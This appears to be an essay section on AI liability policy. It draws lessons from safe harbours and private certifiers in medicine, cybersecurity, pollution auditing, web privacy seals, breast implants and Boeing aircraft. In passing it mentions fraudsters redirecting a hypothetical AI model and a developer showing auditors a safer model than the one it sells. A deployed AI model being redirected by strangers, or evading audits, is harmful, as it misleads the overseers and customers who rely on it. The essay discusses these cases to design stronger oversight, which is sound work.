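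Under a programme in the early 1990s, Maine gave doctors in four specialties an affirmative defence if they followed any of 22 guidelines. Between 58% and 90% of doctors signed up, depending on the specialty. Evaluators compared births in Maine with earlier births there and with births in Vermont and New Hampshire. Participating doctors improved more than others in following the guidelines on fetal distress, and kept better records of compliance. The programme did not reduce caesarean sections, which were falling at least as fast in the comparison groups. Only one in five doctors said it had changed how they practised, and many said they already followed the guidelines.

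Five years into the programme, doctors had used the defence in only one reported claim. The guidelines covered an estimated 3–4% of medical practice in the state, and some had become obsolete. Only 20% of obstetricians joined Florida's programme for caesarean sections, and its evaluators knew of no case in which a doctor had used the defence. Mello and Kachalia conclude that these trials were too limited to be strong evidence for or against safe harbours. That is fair, but the trials do show that a legislature can easily create a defence that doctors rarely use.

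The same could happen with AI. In the earlier example, an affirmative defence cut the cost of 10,000 fraud claims from $120 million to $12 million, on the assumption that Modelco's certificate nearly always covered the harm. If certificates covered only 15% of harms, as the Oregon guidelines did, and the defence succeeded in 90% of those cases, the claims would cost about $104 million on average. The saving would shrink further if careful developers were already winning most of their cases.

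Doctors have another advantage over AI developers, because courts in malpractice cases largely let the profession define good practice. The American Law Institute recently approved a Restatement under which an authoritative guideline can be enough to show that a doctor met the standard of care, unless the patient counters it with other evidence. Two lawyers who represent patients objected that patients do not get the same benefit when a doctor ignores a guideline. *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (Hall, 2025) replies that professional standards carry more weight than industry customs do in ordinary negligence cases.

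AI developers are an industry without a licensed profession or its settled body of practice, and a court may find that every firm in an industry has been careless. There is also a risk that the people writing the standards will weaken them once those standards bring legal protection, a concern Mello and Kachalia raise about medical societies. Patients had some defence against this because clinical trials test many treatments, but AI safety standards seldom have such evidence behind them.

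### Companies that follow security frameworks

Ohio created the first state safe harbour for cybersecurity in 2018. A company that suffers a data breach has an affirmative defence to negligence and other tort claims over its security if it maintained and followed a written programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. Recognised frameworks include those from the federal agency NIST and the payment card industry's standard. When a framework changes, the company has a year to conform to the new version.

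Utah enacted a similar defence in 2021, but a company can lose it if it doesn't act on a known threat within a reasonable time. Connecticut's law, passed the same year, blocks only punitive damages, so victims can still recover their losses. Utah's exception would be especially useful for AI. If Modelco knew that fraudsters had found a way to redirect its model and did nothing for a month, it should not be able to rely on a certificate from the previous year.

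It is difficult to tell whether these laws have prevented any breaches. National companies tend to run a single security programme across all states, so customers in Ohio and Indiana get much the same protection. Firms seldom publish how closely they follow a framework, and most breach lawsuits end before a court rules on the defence. A before-and-after comparison like Maine's would need data from small local firms, which have the most room to improve.

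The defence in Texas's AI Act, which recognises NIST's framework for AI, is only partly similar. Security standards contain many specific controls, such as encrypting card numbers or requiring a second proof of identity at login, and an expert can check whether a company had them. NIST's AI framework instead describes how a firm should organise its work on risk. Parcelco could follow it carefully, record that its agent might send a fraudulent email, and still decide to let the agent email strangers without approval.

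## How certifiers have performed in other industries

Licensing and safe harbours both assume that certified firms are safer than uncertified ones. The best test of private auditing comes from factories in western India, where researchers took their own pollution measurements and compared them with the auditors' reports.

### Polluting factories in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a private audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The written rules looked strict. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, its teams had to requalify every two years, and it could lose the right to audit for filing false reports.

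Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, to the new system for 2009 and 2010.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
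| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees ($480) | 45,000 rupees ($900) |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors knew of | 20% of readings, chosen at random |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

Auditing a typical textile plant properly cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants and auditors told the researchers that a report from an ordinary audit could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

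Staff from engineering colleges did the repeat measurements, or back-checks, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. The colleges never audited these plants themselves. Auditors in the reformed system knew that the colleges would check one in five readings, but not which readings.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the ordinary system without warning their auditors. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 93% of these plants within the legal limit, and 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59% over the limit and 19% in that band. Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

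The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the reformed plants, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. But some false reporting continued. Auditors recorded 39% of soot and dust readings at the reformed plants as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at those in the ordinary group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Part of this gap is due to a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues cap the most extreme readings. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants and was mostly in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly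 changed.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half. Honest audits changed behaviour where a bad result had consequences, so accurate reports might achieve much less under the FRONTIER Act, which sets no penalty for a bad report as such.

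The experiment can't show which reform mattered most, because every reformed plant got all of them. Reported pollution at these plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms also depend on one another. Auditors could simply pocket a higher fee if nobody checked their work, and back-checks would be a weak deterrent if a reputation for leniency still won clients.

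They tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 of benefits. Both figures depend on strong assumptions, and the results might weaken if the back-checkers began colluding with the auditors after the two-year trial.

For AI, this experiment is good evidence about how to audit test results. If an auditor reports that strangers redirected Modelco's model in 1% of attempts, a second team can repeat the test. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether an auditor can judge Modelco's governance infrastructure, because two honest auditors might disagree about whether its managers listen to safety staff.

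### Websites with a privacy seal

Gujarat's audits were compulsory. When certification is voluntary, the result also depends on who applies. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, studied this using about half a million popular websites, some of which displayed a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe.

Edelman assessed the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. Its software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

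Of the 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman adjusted for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

A seal is informative only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

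P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A user who knew this would have trusted a site slightly less if it had the seal.

Self-selection is the likely reason. A dubious site has a lot to gain from a seal that makes it look trustworthy, and TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments, so dishonest sites could get the seal almost as easily as honest ones. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and earned nothing from an applicant it refused. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. None of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require a change at a member site.

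TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. TRUSTe had a point, because its rules did not restrict junk mail or software downloads, so a site could follow them and still fail Edelman's test. But few users would have known that the seal did not cover these practices.

A safe harbour for AI could attract risky firms in a similar way, because firms that are more likely to cause an accident save more on liability. That is useful if the certifier makes those firms improve or turns them away. Otherwise, the most dangerous firms benefit most from the law's protection.

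### Breast implants with the wrong silicone

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone in its approved design. French authorities discovered this in 2010, and the company became insolvent. Its notified body, or outside certifier, was the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which PIP had chosen and paid to check its quality system.

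TÜV Rheinland certified the implant described in PIP's paperwork, but PIP sold a different one. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so PIP hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. The inspectors never had the implants tested or examined the company's business records, which might have shown that it was buying too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sold.

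Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany, sued TÜV Rheinland. The European Court of Justice (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or examine business records. But it had to investigate once it had evidence that a device might not comply, as the Court's adviser had argued (European Court of Justice, 2016). This gave certifiers a perverse incentive not to look for warning signs, because finding them could create a duty to act.

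The Court also confirmed that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left national courts to decide whether patients could sue them (Palmer and Campbell 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*). Those courts disagreed. According to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, a French court in Toulon had held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013 whether or not PIP had deceived it, while German courts had rejected similar claims. Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's claim in 2017, but accepted in another case in 2020 that patients could in principle sue a notified body. In 2021, when victims had been waiting for more than ten years, an appeal court in Paris found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

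European law now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit to such manufacturers at least once every five years. An AI developer could change its product far more often than that. It could also repeat PIP's deception by giving the auditor a well-protected model and selling customers a different one.

### Boeing's own certifiers

In American aviation, many certifiers work for the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets companies such as Boeing appoint employees to check designs on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than most officials could, but Boeing pays and supervises them.

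Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. The main account of how the FAA approved the aircraft is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

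The FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw the company had about 24 engineers for roughly 1,500 Boeing representatives, or more than 60 per engineer.

The most damaging failure was that important facts did not reach the FAA in time. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, a situation the pilot considered catastrophic. Several representatives knew about the test, but none told the FAA, because no rule specifically required them to. The FAA officials who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual did not learn until after the first crash that Boeing had redesigned it in March 2016 to give it more power over the aircraft.

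An FAA reform in 2005 had made such silence more likely. The agency used to appoint individual engineers who dealt with it directly. Under the new system, Boeing chose the representatives, and they dealt with the FAA through Boeing managers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% feared the consequences of reporting it.

This report should be read with some caution because a congressional majority wrote it after a disaster, and it examined no other manufacturer's representatives. It also can't prove that an outside certifier would have caught the fault. But an international panel of regulators found similar problems with staffing and communication, and the decision not to share the simulator result is damning under any interpretation. A law that lets AI developers certify themselves should at least require their certifiers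 to report serious safety concerns to the regulator, and should protect them when they do.

In 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for 787s. To test whether Boeing could certify finished aircraft, the FAA and the company began issuing the certificates in alternate weeks in September 2025. The FAA (2026) said that the two had similar findings on production quality over eight months, and it let Boeing issue all the certificates again from July 20, 2026.

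This was a more systematic test than the FAA's attempt to restore Boeing's powers in 2023. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026) describes an inspector general's finding that, for the 787, that attempt was based on only three inspections. But alternating weeks are a weaker check than Gujarat's surprise visits if factory staff know whose week it is. The final certificate also confirms only that an aircraft matches its approved design, and the MAX's fatal flaw was in the design.

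### Certifiers with better records

American aviation has had an excellent safety record while regulators delegated much of the certification work to manufacturers. In 2018, four manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. American airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, though that figure excludes the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which happened on foreign airlines. Aviation safety also depends on trained pilots, compulsory maintenance and public investigation of accidents, so certifiers are not solely responsible for this record.

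Product-safety laboratories are probably a better model for private certifiers. Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 with support from fire insurers, tests products such as electrical appliances. It also visits factories unannounced to check that the goods in production match the sample it tested. TÜV Rheinland made no unannounced visits to PIP. Manufacturers choose and pay the laboratory, but it has thousands of clients, so losing one would do it little harm.

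The main evidence for these laboratories is that insurers, retailers and officials have long relied on them. These groups lose money when products fail, so they have more reason than a casual website user to notice a bad certifier. This evidence is still much weaker than that from the Gujarat experiment. Electrical fires would probably have become rarer anyway as wiring and building codes improved.

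Edelman also studied BBBOnLine, a stricter competitor of TRUSTe that required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record on complaints. Only three of its 287 sites (1%) were untrustworthy. This may be luck, because three or fewer would fail about 7% of the time even if its members were no better than other sites. Among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the estimate suggested that members were more likely to be untrustworthy than other sites, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

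BBBOnLine's privacy programme had a backlog of applications, issued only 631 certificates and eventually closed to new applicants. A strict voluntary certifier may struggle to survive alongside a lenient one that users trust just as much.

### A market with five customers

Certifiers of frontier AI would have far fewer potential clients than Gujarat's auditors or Underwriters Laboratories. If three certifiers served five leading developers, each would depend heavily on one or two clients. Duflo and colleagues cite research that compared a credit-rating agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

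If a public body chose the certifier, most of this pressure would disappear, because certifiers could no longer win clients by being lenient. But a simple lottery would work badly with so few firms. If each developer drew one of the three certifiers at random, there would be a 38% chance that at least one certifier got no work. The public body should instead fix each certifier's share of the work, as the Gujarat researchers did based on capacity, and randomize only the pairings. Each pairing should last about three years, since an auditor may need months to learn how a developer works.

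A central fund could pay the certifiers from a levy on developers. Developers would still have a strong interest in keeping the levy low, so the law should tie it to what a proper audit costs. California instead lets independent verification organizations (IVOs) charge their clients a market rate. If it keeps that rule, officials should at least watch for suspiciously low prices, because an auditor that sold a $1 million audit for $400,000 would probably be skipping much of the work.

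Random re-inspection needs a different design too. Checking 20% of the audits would mean checking one developer a year, which is too few to reveal much about any certifier. A public laboratory could instead repeat 20% of the tests in every audit. If an auditor had falsified ten of 200 results, repeating 40 at random would have a 90% chance of catching at least one. The laboratory should not sell audits, or it would have a reason to find fault with its competitors.

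Certifiers also need access that the developer can't prepare for or control. They should be able to copy the model, without notice, from the system that serves customers, and to see the logs of computing use. Those logs could reveal an undisclosed training run, much as PIP's purchase records might have revealed its fraud. With only five developers, a regulator could afford to keep inspectors at each one. But the FAA had an office devoted to Boeing, and in 2017 unions representing the office's staff complained that it focused on meeting Boeing's certification needs. Inspectors should therefore move between developers every few years and report to someone outside the team assigned to that developer.

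A certifier should be liable for its own negligence, because victims may have nobody else to sue when the certified firm is insolvent, as PIP was. TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certificates, and the law should make such disclaimers ineffective against victims. The law should also treat a failure to make reasonable checks as negligence, so that a certifier can't avoid liability by not looking.

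Liability alone would not make a small certifier careful enough. A certifier that earns $10 million a year could not pay for a $1 billion accident, and it might leave the market if it had to insure against the full amount. If liability were capped at perhaps $50 million and backed by compulsory insurance, such an accident would still cost a negligent certifier or its insurer five years of the certifier's revenue. Victims would need another source of compensation for the rest, which is a reason to keep the developer liable as well.
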